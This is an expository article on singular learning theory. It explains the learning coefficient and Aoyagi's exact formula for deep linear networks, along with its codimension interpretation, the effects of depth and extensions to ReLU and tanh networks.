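# The exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks

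## What the learning coefficient measures

A deep linear network is a neural network with no nonlinear function between its layers. It multiplies the input vector x by N weight matrices in turn, so its output is A_N ⋯ A_2 A_1 x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but theorists study the layered form because the layers change how the network learns. The learning coefficient, written λ, captures one part of that change. It governs how fast Bayesian learning improves as data accumulate. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in 2001 for statistical models in general, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for it in deep linear networks.

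Deep linear networks are interesting because many weight settings give the same map. In a network with two weight matrices, replacing A_1 by PA_1 and A_2 by A_2P⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P of matching size, leaves the product A_2A_1 unchanged. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, treat such replacements as changes of basis in the hidden layers. A hidden layer of width H allows an H²-dimensional family of them. A network with widths 10, 10 and 10 uses 200 weights to represent a map with 100 entries.

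A statistical model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same distribution and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how much the model's predictions change when the parameters change slightly. If it is invertible, every small parameter change alters the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular, and every deep linear network with two or more matrices fails both.

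An old measure of complexity for regular models is half the number of parameters, and the half comes from geometry. The excess loss K(w) of a parameter setting w is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss the model can reach. Near the single minimum of a regular model with d parameters, K is approximately quadratic, so the settings with K below a small tolerance ε approximately fill an ellipsoid. Each of the d axes has a length proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and each parameter adds one half to the exponent. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models of different sizes, penalises a model by (d/2) log n for the same reason, where n is the number of data points.

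In a singular model, the loss has flat directions. Along a direction that leaves the map unchanged, the low-loss region does not shrink as ε falls, so the exponent d/2 is too large. Leaving the flat directions out of d corrects the exponent where the set of optimal parameters is smooth and the loss rises quadratically away from it. But the set can cross itself, and at a crossing there is no fixed number of flat directions to leave out.

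### Volume near the minimum

Watanabe's theory keeps the volume and gives up the bowl. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings with K(w) < ε. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains, for an analytic excess loss this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(θ−1)

as ε goes to zero. Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and θ, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. A small λ means that a lot of volume survives at a small tolerance, in other words that many settings are nearly as good as the best. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put this in terms of information: when θ = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs about λ more bits to specify the low-loss region.

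Two losses in two parameters show the difference. Let a and b both range from −1 to 1.

The first is K = a² + b², a regular model. The settings with K < ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. So λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters, and θ = 1.

The second is K = a²b². It belongs to the smallest deep linear network there is, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, when the true map is zero: the network computes bax, and up to a constant factor its mean squared error is a²b². The optimal settings are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The condition K < ε means |ab| < √ε, and integrating over the square gives

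V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε).

The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square, while the region around the cross covers about 5.6%.

### What λ does in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution over the parameters, reweights it by how well each setting explains the data, and predicts by averaging over the resulting posterior. The free energy F_n is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, assigns to the n observed data points. A lower free energy means a better account of the data. Watanabe proved that

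F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (θ−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where L_n(w_0) is the average loss of an optimal parameter w_0 on the data.

A rough argument shows why the volume exponent appears here. A setting w has weight of about exp(−nK(w)) relative to the best setting. This weight is negligible unless K(w) is of order 1/n or less, so its integral over the prior is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(θ−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the two middle terms. The full proof must also control the random difference between the sample loss and the expected loss, and that difference goes into the bounded remainder.

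For the a²b² network with 10,000 data points, λ log n is about 4.6 and log log n is about 2.2, which leaves a complexity penalty of 2.4. The regular formula for two parameters gives 9.2. At ordinary sample sizes, neither the log log n term nor the bounded remainder is negligible.

The expected loss on a new data point after n observations equals the expected free energy at n+1 minus that at n. Since log(n+1) − log n is close to 1/n, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. The multiplicity does not affect this excess at this order. The excess is the Bayesian generalization error, and λ sets the speed of learning because a model with half the λ needs half the data for the same error.

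Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, tested the λ/n law on 200 noisy 8 × 8 matrices around a true matrix of rank 2. The model was a product of an 8 × H and an H × 8 matrix, which has the same learning coefficient as the corresponding two-layer linear network. With H = 2, the coefficient is 14 and the predicted error is 0.07; the average error over 200 trials was 0.071. With H = 6, the coefficient is 24 and the predicted error is 0.12; the measured average was 0.117. Using half the number of weights (96 when H = 6) as the coefficient would have given a prediction of 0.24. Subtracting the 36 change-of-basis directions before halving gives a coefficient of 30 and a prediction of 0.15, which is still too high. The Akaike information criterion, an estimate of prediction error built for regular models, also gave 0.150.

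These results are asymptotic, so n must be large, and the theory alone does not determine how large. The prior must be positive at the optimal parameters, because a prior that vanishes there can raise λ. Jeffreys' prior, a classical "objective" choice, is zero at singularities and raises λ to at least d/2. The results also require relatively finite variance, which means that the squared difference in log-likelihood between an optimal setting and w on a single data point, averaged over the data, must stay below a constant times K(w). A setting that is nearly optimal on average therefore cannot do much better than the optimum on some data points and much worse on others. This condition holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution, as it does when a deep linear network learns from data generated by a suitable linear map with Gaussian noise. Where the condition fails, the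 free energy can grow differently. The theorems apply to Bayesian averaging and do not cover networks trained by gradient descent.

### Reading λ from exponents

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold and define it through an integral. The integrand is the excess loss raised to a negative power, K(w)^(−s), which blows up at the optimal parameters, faster for larger s. The threshold is the smallest s at which the integral over a neighbourhood of the optimum diverges. For K = a²b² on the square, the integral splits into two equal factors. It is finite only when s < 1/2, and then equals 4/(1−2s)², so λ = 1/2. The denominator vanishes to second order at s = 1/2, and that order is the multiplicity, θ = 2. For K = a² + b² on the unit disc, polar coordinates give π/(1−s), so λ = 1 and θ = 1.

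Both integrals are easy because the losses are simple. In general K is a tangled polynomial or power series, and the way to untangle it is resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that one can always find new coordinates u, patch by patch, in which the loss becomes a single monomial,

K = u_1^(2k_1) u_2^(2k_2) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

while the volume element picks up a factor |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| times something positive. The integral then breaks into one-variable pieces of the form ∫ |u|^(h−2ks) du, each finite exactly when s < (h+1)/(2k). So λ is the smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and θ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives this proof in a few lines.

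The loss a²b² is already a monomial. Both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so both ratios are 1/2, and the tie gives θ = 2. The regular loss a² + b² needs a change of variables first. Substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), with area element |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the ratio. Now k = 1 and h = 1, and the ratio is (1+1)/2 = 1. A second patch, with the roles of a and b swapped, covers the remaining directions and gives the same ratio.

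Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, lists shortcuts that avoid some of this work. When two losses depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. Since a² alone has coefficient 1/2, the two examples have coefficients 1 and 1/2.

### Global and local coefficients

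The same volume law holds in a small ball around a chosen minimum, and Lau and colleagues call its exponent there the local learning coefficient. The global λ, which describes the whole parameter space, is the smallest local value over all global minima, because for small ε the region with the smallest exponent contributes most of the volume.

The local and global coefficients can differ even in a small deep linear network. Suppose the width-one network has a second output, with weight a into the hidden unit and weights b_1 and b_2 out of it. If the true map is zero, the excess loss is proportional to a²(b_1² + b_2²), and there are two kinds of optimum. Where b_1 = b_2 = 0 and a is not zero, the loss behaves like b_1² + b_2², so the local coefficient is 1. Where a = 0, the local coefficient is 1/2. The global λ is the smaller of these, 1/2, and a Bayesian learner with enough data puts nearly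 all its posterior weight near a = 0, even though every optimum computes the same map.

The coefficient also depends on the true map. If this network's true map is nonzero, every optimum has coefficient 1. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives a nonlinear analogue of the width-one case, the function b·a^m·x^m with m at least 2. For this function, λ is 1/(2m) when the true function is zero and 1/2 otherwise.

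Exact values of λ are rare because finding one requires resolving the loss at its worst optimal point. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that good coordinates exist, but computing them is usually impractical. A common shortcut is to read λ off the Newton polyhedron, a convex region drawn from the exponents in K. Aoyagi points out that learning models tend to be degenerate in a way that makes this shortcut fail, and that their singular points are not isolated. Even the two-parameter case was hard until recently. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first deterministic algorithm that handles every polynomial in two variables.

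For larger models, mathematicians have mostly worked case by case, on mixture models, Boltzmann machines, matrix factorization and a few others. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that there are still no broadly applicable formulas for networks with one hidden layer and a general analytic activation function, and gives upper bounds instead. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call exact computation "generally impossible" in realistic machine learning settings. Sampling can estimate the coefficient, but the estimates need to be checked against known values. For deep linear networks, Aoyagi's theorem gives the exact value for every depth, choice of widths and rank of the true map.

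## Aoyagi's formula and why it holds

The theorem concerns regression in which the model adds independent Gaussian noise to each output of the network, and the data come from a true linear map B with the same noise. The network must be able to represent B, so the rank r of B cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. The inputs must vary in every direction, since otherwise the data leave part of B undetermined. The prior must also be positive at the optimal parameters. Under these conditions, λ and θ depend only on r and the layer widths H_0, …, H_N.

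In 2025 Aoyagi restated the theorem for networks with a bias vector in every layer. The biases add H_N/2 to λ at any depth, because they all merge into one constant vector at the output. The rest of this section omits the biases.

### Computing λ and θ

The reduced widths are the layer widths minus r, sorted from smallest to largest as m_0 ≤ m_1 ≤ ⋯ ≤ m_N. The formula uses the ℓ+1 smallest, where ℓ is chosen so that their sum S is at least ℓ times the largest selected width and less than ℓ times the smallest width left out. Exactly one ℓ satisfies both conditions. The quickest way to find it is to start with the two smallest reduced widths, where ℓ = 1, and add the next one as long as it is no larger than S/ℓ, updating S and ℓ each time.

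Now let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M−1)ℓ, which is a whole number from 1 to ℓ. Then

λ = [r(H_0 + H_N) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − (m_0² + ⋯ + m_ℓ²)/4

θ = a(ℓ−a) + 1.

Take a network of five matrices with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, and let the true map be zero, so r = 0 and the reduced widths are the widths themselves. The two smallest add up to 14, and 8 is below 14, so it joins them. The sum is now 22 with ℓ = 2, and 9 is below 11, so it joins too. With S = 31 and ℓ = 3 the limit is 10⅓, and 12 is too wide. So M = 11 and a = 1, which gives

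λ = 2/12 + 961/12 − 243/4 = 19.5

and θ = 3. The network has 441 weights in this order, and half of that is 220.5.

The calculation does not use the widths of the two widest layers. Widening both to 1,000 units brings the number of weights above a million but leaves λ at 19.5. Reordering the layers also leaves λ unchanged, as long as r = 0.

For a nonzero map, λ depends on which layers are at the ends, because the input and output widths appear in the first term. Rearranging the hidden layers does not change λ. If B has rank 3, the reduced widths are 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the last three terms of the formula add up to 7. If the end layers have widths 7 and 13, the first term is 25.5 and λ = 32.5. If they both have width 7, the first term is 16.5 and λ = 23.5.

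If B has the largest rank the network can represent, at least one reduced width is zero. The last three terms then cancel and θ = 1. In the original order, a map of rank 7 has λ = 45.5, which is half of 91, the number of entries in the 13 × 7 matrix B.

### The two-matrix case

The case N = 2, which statisticians call reduced rank regression, is much older. Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) found its coefficient in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*. Their answer has four cases, which the general rule reproduces. In three of them, one layer (input, hidden or output) has a reduced width larger than the other two combined. The rule leaves that layer out, and apart from the term in r, λ is half the product of the other two reduced widths. In the fourth case, no layer is that wide, and the rule includes all three.

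When all widths equal d and r = 0, the fourth case applies, and the formula gives 3d²/8 for even d and (3d²+1)/8 for odd d. Kurumadani uses these values to check a general upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. The bound matches the exact coefficient in the other three cases, but here it gives d²/2, which is about a third too high. The 2 × 2 calculation below shows where the difference comes from.

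### Reducing the loss to a product of matrices

Let P = A_N ⋯ A_1. With noise of variance 1, the excess loss is half the average of ‖(P − B)x‖² over the inputs. If the inputs vary in every direction, this average lies between two positive constant multiples of ‖P − B‖², the sum of the squared entries of P − B. Constant factors in the loss only rescale ε and do not affect the exponents, so we can work with ‖P − B‖² and ignore the input distribution.

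A lemma of Aoyagi's then simplifies the algebra. Suppose the loss is a sum of squares f_1² + f_2² + ⋯, and suppose each f is a sum of functions g_1, g_2, … multiplied by analytic functions, and each g is likewise a sum of the f's multiplied by analytic functions. Then g_1² + g_2² + ⋯ has the same λ and θ as the loss. We can therefore apply row and column operations to P − B, much as in Gaussian elimination, without changing λ or θ.

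The first use is to split off the true map. Choose bases for the input and output in which B has r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and cut P into four blocks to match:

- P_11, the r × r block at the top left, which must equal the identity
- P_12 and P_21, the blocks beside and below it, which must be zero
- P_22, the remaining block, which must also be zero.

Near an optimum, P_11 is invertible, so block elimination can clear the blocks beside and below it. This turns the bottom-right block into P_22 − P_21 P_11⁻¹ P_12. In suitable coordinates, this new block is also a product of N matrices, C_N ⋯ C_1, whose sizes are the reduced widths. Roughly, r units in each layer compute the true map, and the remaining units form a smaller network that has to compute zero.

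P_11 − I, P_12 and P_21 have r² + r(H_0−r) + r(H_N−r) = r(H_0+H_N−r) entries in total. These entries act as independent coordinates, and each enters the loss as a plain square, so each adds 1/2 to λ. Together they contribute r(H_0+H_N−r)/2, the first term of the formula. The spare network depends on separate parameters, so its coefficient adds to this term.

The remaining step is to find the coefficient of ‖C_N ⋯ C_1‖². This loss has many zeros, but it is enough to study the point where all the matrices are zero. Shrinking every weight of an optimum by the same factor leaves the product at zero and multiplies the nearby loss by a constant, so the local coefficient stays the same. Every neighbourhood of the origin therefore contains a scaled copy of every optimum, so no optimum can have a smaller coefficient than the origin. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) credits the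 general result for homogeneous polynomials to a 2013 theorem by Aoyagi. In the original network, the origin corresponds to matrices with r ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses these matrices as an example of an optimum where the local coefficient equals the global one.

### Resolving the product

The case of two 2 × 2 matrices with r = 0 shows the method. In one patch of a blow-up, the basic step in resolving a singularity, C_1 becomes a number u times a matrix with rows (1, p) and (q, s). This substitution multiplies the volume element by |u|³. The other three patches each put the 1 in a different position and work the same way.

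Let c_1 and c_2 be the columns of C_2. The columns of C_2C_1 are then u(c_1 + qc_2) and u(pc_1 + sc_2). Use g = c_1 + qc_2 as a coordinate in place of c_1. Subtracting p times the first column from the second leaves u(s − pq)c_2, and t = s − pq can replace s as a coordinate. By the lemma, one can now study the loss

u²(|g|² + t²|c_2|²).

The factors depend on separate variables, so the rules for sums and products of losses give the coefficient. For u, the exponents are k = 1 and h = 3, which gives the ratio (3+1)/2 = 2. Inside the bracket, the two coordinates of g contribute 1/2 each. The term t²|c_2|² is a product of losses with coefficients 1/2 and 1, so it contributes the smaller, 1/2. The bracket therefore has coefficient 3/2. Since the whole loss is a product, its coefficient is the smaller of 2 and 3/2, so λ = 3/2. The formula gives the same value, since 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2 when S = 6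 and ℓ = 2.

In larger networks, t and c_2 become matrices, and another product of matrices remains inside the bracket. This product needs further blow-ups, each of which produces new candidate ratios. In the general proof, Aoyagi repeats such steps for any number of matrices of any size. The selection rule comes from finding the smallest ratio, which is why only the relatively narrow layers count.

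### Half the codimension

*The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) starts from the same 2 × 2 case. A product AB can be zero in three ways: A is zero, B is zero, or both have rank at most 1 and A sends the image of B to zero. The first two each impose four independent conditions on the eight entries, and the third imposes three. The blow-up above gives ratios that are half these numbers: 2 where C_1 = 0, 2 where C_2 = 0, and 3/2 where both matrices have rank 1. Kurumadani's bound of d²/2 is also 2 when d = 2, the value for setting one whole matrix to zero.

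The number of conditions is the codimension of the set, which is the number of parameters minus the set's dimension. If a set has pieces of different dimensions, its codimension is that of the piece with the highest dimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that Aoyagi's λ is half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters, for any widths and any r. In the example with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, the codimension is 39.

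One half of this statement is true of any model with an analytic loss. Near a smooth point of the largest piece, the loss rises at most quadratically with distance. The region with loss below ε therefore contains a tube around the piece with radius proportional to √ε. If the piece has codimension C, the tube's volume is proportional to ε^(C/2), so λ cannot exceed C/2. It can be smaller, however. Lau and colleagues give the example a²b⁴, whose zeros are two crossing lines of codimension 1. The loss is so flat across the line b = 0 that λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. In deep linear networks, λ always equals C/2. *From Global to Local* concludes from this that these networks do not show the full range of degeneracy that other models can have.

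This turns the calculation of λ into a counting problem. The set of weights that compute a given linear map is usually not a manifold, but *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, by Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, describes how to divide it by rank into manifolds of various dimensions. The codimension of the set depends only on the highest of these dimensions.

Suppose that all widths equal d and r = 0. The input space has d dimensions, and the network has to send all of them to zero somewhere along the way. Let e_i be the number of dimensions lost at the i-th matrix, so that e_1 + ⋯ + e_N = d. This has two costs:

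- A d × d matrix that sends an e_i-dimensional space to zero must satisfy e_i² conditions.
- That space must lie inside what is left of the signal, which has already lost e_1 + ⋯ + e_(i−1) dimensions. This adds e_i(e_1 + ⋯ + e_(i−1)) conditions.

The total over all the matrices is (d² + e_1² + ⋯ + e_N²)/2. Among the ways to compute zero, the total is smallest when the lost dimensions are spread as evenly as possible over the matrices, because that minimizes the sum of squares. For two 2 × 2 matrices, the total is 3 if each matrix loses one dimension and 4 if one matrix loses both.

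With unequal widths, losing a dimension at a wider layer costs more. For reduced widths in increasing order, the codimension is the smallest value of

[m_0² + e_1² + ⋯ + e_N²]/2 + e_1(m_1−m_0) + ⋯ + e_N(m_N−m_0),

where the e_i are whole numbers, none of them negative, that add up to m_0. This is the integer program of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, slightly rearranged.

The program also explains the odd-looking parts of Aoyagi's formula. If the e_i could be fractions, the best choice would be e_i = S/ℓ − m_i for the selected layers and zero for the others. A layer wider than S/ℓ would get a negative share, so it is left out, which is exactly the selection rule. In the main example S/ℓ is 10⅓, and the fractional shares are 3⅓ for the second layer of width 7, 2⅓ for the layer of width 8 and 1⅓ for the layer of width 9. They add up to 7, as required.

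But the shares have to be whole numbers, so a of them round up and the other ℓ−a round down. The rounding adds a(ℓ−a)/(2ℓ) to the codimension, and half of that is the second term in the formula for λ. Here one share rounds up, and it can be any of the three. The program therefore has three optimal solutions, (4, 2, 1, 0, 0), (3, 3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 0, 0), each with codimension 39. Setting the first matrix to zero, which corresponds to (7, 0, 0, 0, 0), gives codimension 49.

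### Why the order of the layers does not matter

The set of weights that compute zero changes with the order of the widths, but its codimension does not, which surprised Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. Widths 2, 2, 3 give a network with 10 weights, and the set has three pieces, two of codimension 4 and one of codimension 6. Widths 2, 3, 2 give 12 weights and two pieces, both of codimension 4, and λ is 2 in both orders.

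Their proof of this uses a power series in a variable q. Let 𝒫_s = 1/((1−q)(1−q²)⋯(1−q^s)), with 𝒫_0 = 1. The series is the sum of (−1)^s q^(s(s−1)/2) 𝒫_s ∏_i 𝒫_(H_i−s) over s from 0 to the smallest width, where the product has one factor for every layer. The lowest exponent of q in the sum is the codimension for r = 0, and the coefficient of that term is the number of largest pieces. Each term depends on the widths only through a product over the layers, so their order doesn't matter. For widths 1, 1, 1 the sum is 1/(1−q)³ − 1/(1−q), which begins with 2q. This matches the two crossing lines where a²b² = 0, which have codimension 1.

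Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also described the largest pieces explicitly for networks whose widths only increase or only decrease. Koncki and Rimányi extended the description to widths in any order.

### How far the two results support each other

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi computed the codimension independently, then compared their formula with Aoyagi's and found that the codimension is exactly twice λ. Their calculation and the tube argument together prove, without Aoyagi's result, that λ is at most half the codimension. The proof that λ is no smaller than this still depends on Aoyagi's blow-ups.

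The 2024 text of their paper also gives the multiplicity incorrectly as a(ℓ−a), instead of a(ℓ−a) + 1. For example, the width-one network with loss a²b² has widths 1, 1, 1, so S = 3, ℓ = 2 and a = 1. Direct integration gives θ = 2, as does Aoyagi's formula, but the version without the 1 gives θ = 1. That version also gives zero whenever ℓ divides S, which is impossible for a multiplicity.

Koncki and Rimányi use θ for the number of largest pieces, not the multiplicity. The two numbers often coincide, as they do in the main example, where both are 3. They differ for four 2 × 2 matrices. In the largest pieces of the set where the product is zero, two of the matrices each lose one dimension. There are six ways to choose the two, so the set has six largest pieces, but the multiplicity is 5. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relationship between the two numbers.

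## Why the coefficient is below half the parameter count

Depth puts λ below half the parameter count in two ways. It adds weights without letting the network compute any new maps, and it lowers λ itself when the true map has low rank. The table shows both effects for a network whose layers all have width 10. The values of λ come from Aoyagi's formula.

| Weight matrices N | Half the parameter count | λ at r = 0 | λ at r = 5 | λ at r = 10 |
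|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

Most of the gap between λ and half the parameter count comes from the added weights. With 20 matrices and a true map of zero, the gap is 972.5, of which the added weights account for 950 and the fall in λ for 22.5.

When the map has full rank, changes of basis in the hidden layers account for the entire gap of 950 between λ and half the parameter count. With 20 matrices, the 19 hidden layers contribute 1,900 such directions. Subtracting these from the 2,000 weights leaves 100, and half of that is 50. Nothing else lowers λ, so it is 50 at every depth. Near such a map, the network behaves like a regular model with redundant coordinates.

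At low rank, λ falls further because different matrices can send different spare dimensions to zero. If all widths equal d, λ stops falling once N reaches d − r. With d = 10 and r = 0, for example, ten matrices can each lose one dimension, which leaves none for an eleventh. For r = 0 the floor is d(d+1)/4. The total fall from one matrix to the floor is (d−r)(d−r−1)/4, which is always less than half of the one-matrix value. For d = 10, the fall is 22.5 at r = 0, 5 at r = 5 and 0 at r = 9.

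### Aoyagi's argument for depth

Aoyagi reads the fall in λ as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. Averaging the model over the prior gives a distribution for the whole data set, and the divergence between the true distribution and this one grows like λ log n. A smaller λ therefore means a better model of the data, even though the deeper network has more parameters.

With 1,000 data points and a true map of zero, the leading term of the Bayesian error, λ/n, falls from 0.050 for one matrix to 0.0275 for ten. A single matrix would need about 1,800 data points to reach 0.0275. For 20 matrices, using half the parameter count in place of λ would give 1.0. The learner does not need to know the true map's rank in advance, and if the rank is full, λ is no higher than for a single matrix.

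Adding a hidden layer never raises λ, provided that the network can still represent the true map. If the true map is zero, λ does not depend on the order of the widths, so we can put the new layer last. Any weights whose product was zero before still give zero, whatever the new matrix is, so the codimension cannot grow. For other maps, the same argument applies to the reduced widths.

Aoyagi also suggests a link to double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger. A λ that falls with depth is consistent with the final fall but can't produce the rise, because λ never increases with depth. The formula also describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, whereas the peak in test error typically appears when a model is just large enough to fit its training data.

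### Depth as a prior over maps

If no hidden layer is narrower than both ends, a single matrix can compute every map that the deep network can. The likelihood depends on the weights only through their product, so depth changes only the prior over maps. A Bayesian learner with 20 matrices makes exactly the same predictions as a learner with one matrix if the one-matrix learner's prior is the distribution of the product of the 20.

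That prior favours low rank. Its density must be unbounded near the zero map, because a single 10 × 10 matrix with a bounded prior density has a λ of at least 50. For example, in a network of width one whose weights are each uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that the product of the weights lies within 0.01 of zero is 1% for one weight, 5.6% for two and 51% for five.

This helps a learner when the true map is near zero and hurts it otherwise. If the true product is 0.5, the prior density there is about 100 times lower with five weights than with one. That raises the free energy by about 4.6, which is as much as the λ log n term for this network at 10,000 data points. The increase is in the bounded remainder and λ is 1/2 at both depths, so comparing learning coefficients does not reveal it.

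How much depth helps depends on how often the maps worth learning have low rank. For such maps, a narrow hidden layer can reduce λ further. When the map has rank 5, a hidden layer of width 5 brings λ down to 37.5, while depth without a bottleneck brings it down only to 45. However, the network with the bottleneck can't represent a map of rank 6.

Earlier work on networks with one hidden layer found a similar tendency towards small maps. *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach* analyses a variant of Bayesian learning that treats some of the weights as hyperparameters and needs less computation than the full method. With enough data, this variant becomes equivalent to James–Stein shrinkage, a classical method that moves noisy estimates towards zero. In typical cases, the variant behaves much like full Bayesian learning.

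### Bayesian averaging and gradient descent

These results don't necessarily apply to a network trained by gradient descent, which picks one weight setting instead of averaging over the many that fit about equally well, as a Bayesian learner does. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) ran gradient descent on the full training set and compared linear networks of the right size with networks that had surplus hidden units. The surplus units led to strong overtraining, where error on new data rises again as training continues.

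Depth affects the path that gradient descent takes. Shimizu and Aoyagi note in *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks* that multilayer and single-layer versions of the same linear map learn differently and end at different solutions. The learning coefficient does not describe these dynamics, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi say their geometric results do not directly bear on them.

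*From Global to Local* points out that Aoyagi's theorem gives only the smallest local coefficient. Suppose that the true map is zero, the first of the 20 matrices is zero and all the others are invertible. Then the loss near this point constrains only the 100 entries of the first matrix, so the local coefficient is 50, the same as for a single matrix. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior puts almost no weight near such points, but a training run can end at one.

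### How much data the asymptotics need

Even for a Bayesian learner, λ alone can be a poor guide at ordinary sample sizes. With 20 matrices of width 10 and r = 0, the multiplicity θ is 101. At n = 1,000, λ log n is about 190 and (θ−1) log log n is about 193, which leaves a complexity penalty of about −3. The true penalty can't be negative on average, because it is the divergence in Aoyagi's argument. The bounded remainder must therefore make up the difference, but the formula doesn't give its size.

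The generalization error has the same problem. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives its expansion as λ/n − (θ−1)/(n log n) plus smaller terms. For the 20-matrix network at n = 1,000, the correction is 0.0145, more than half of the leading term, 0.0275. The correction does not fall below a tenth of the leading term until n is about 6 × 10¹⁵.

A network of ten matrices is a safer comparison, because θ = 1 and both corrections are zero. Each further matrix adds 10 to θ without changing λ. The sign of the correction favours depth, so the 20-matrix network may well do better than 0.0275. But deeper networks need more data before the formula gives a usable number.

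### Depth and random bottlenecks

Lau and colleagues plot λ for many random deep linear networks with 2 to 800 layers. They drew every width at random between 100 and 2,000, then drew the rank of the true map between zero and the narrowest width. λ decreases with depth while the parameter count grows.

Increasing the depth in this design also tends to shrink the narrowest layer, because a deeper network has more randomly drawn widths. The smallest width averages about 575 among 3 random widths and about 102 among 801, so the average rank of the true map falls from about 288 to about 51.

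Rank has a large effect on λ. The first term of Aoyagi's formula depends only on the rank and the two end widths. If both end layers have the average width of 1,050, this term is about 261,000 at rank 288 and about 52,000 at rank 51. The change in rank alone reduces the term by a factor of five, whereas adding depth at fixed equal widths reduces λ by less than half. Some of the decline in the plot is due to depth, but measuring how much would require a plot with fixed widths and rank.

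### Networks with nonlinear units

Adding biases raises every λ in the table by just 5. Nonlinear units have a much larger effect, and most results for them are bounds or apply only to networks with one hidden layer.

Aoyagi computes λ exactly for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The proof divides the input space into regions where the set of active units is fixed, so the network is linear in each region. It makes the same assumptions about the noise, the true function and the prior as the linear theorem, and it discards units that are never active on the inputs. The remaining hidden units fall into groups, and λ is the sum of the groups' coefficients, each calculated as for a two-matrix linear network with one extra input for the bias. The groups and their ranks depend on the optimal weights,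 so the widths and a single rank no longer determine λ.

Aoyagi concludes that ReLU networks share the learning coefficients of linear ones, but a ReLU network's coefficient can be much closer to half its parameter count. A network with 9 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 200 parameters, including the hidden biases. If every hidden unit forms its own group of rank 1, each contributes 9.5 and λ is 95, against a half-count of 100. The difference of 5 comes from one redundancy per unit, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. A linear network of the same size, with the bias as a tenth input, has λ = 50 at full rank. Linear networks have more redundancy because their hidden units can be mixed with one another, which is mostly not possible for ReLU units.

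The theorem also cannot show that depth lowers λ in ReLU networks, because it covers only networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that the free energy stays bounded when the network has more layers than it needs to represent the true function. Surplus layers therefore do no harm by this measure, though the result does not show that they help.

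Aoyagi's softmax result is exact too, but its model adds Gaussian noise to the softmax outputs instead of drawing a class label. Softmax turns the network's outputs into proportions, which stay the same if the same number is added to every output. Only the differences between outputs matter, so λ is calculated with one fewer output. For a single 10 × 10 matrix, this lowers λ from 50 to 45.

Kurumadani's 2026 bounds apply to networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations, such as tanh or swish. For polynomial activations, they apply only when the true function has no hidden units. The bounds match the known exact values for networks with one input but can be too high for networks with more inputs, as they are for some linear networks.

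For a tanh network with one input, 10 hidden units and one output, half the parameter count is 10. If the true function is zero, half the codimension of the set of optimal weights is 5, but Kurumadani's formula gives a local learning coefficient of only 11/7, or about 1.57, at the point where all the weights are zero. The network's output is a power series in x, and every coefficient in the series must vanish for the output to be zero. The coefficients of x³, x⁵ and higher powers involve high powers of the input weights, so they are tiny when those weights are small, which makes the loss much flatter than a quadratic. Deep linear networks never show this extra flatness, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

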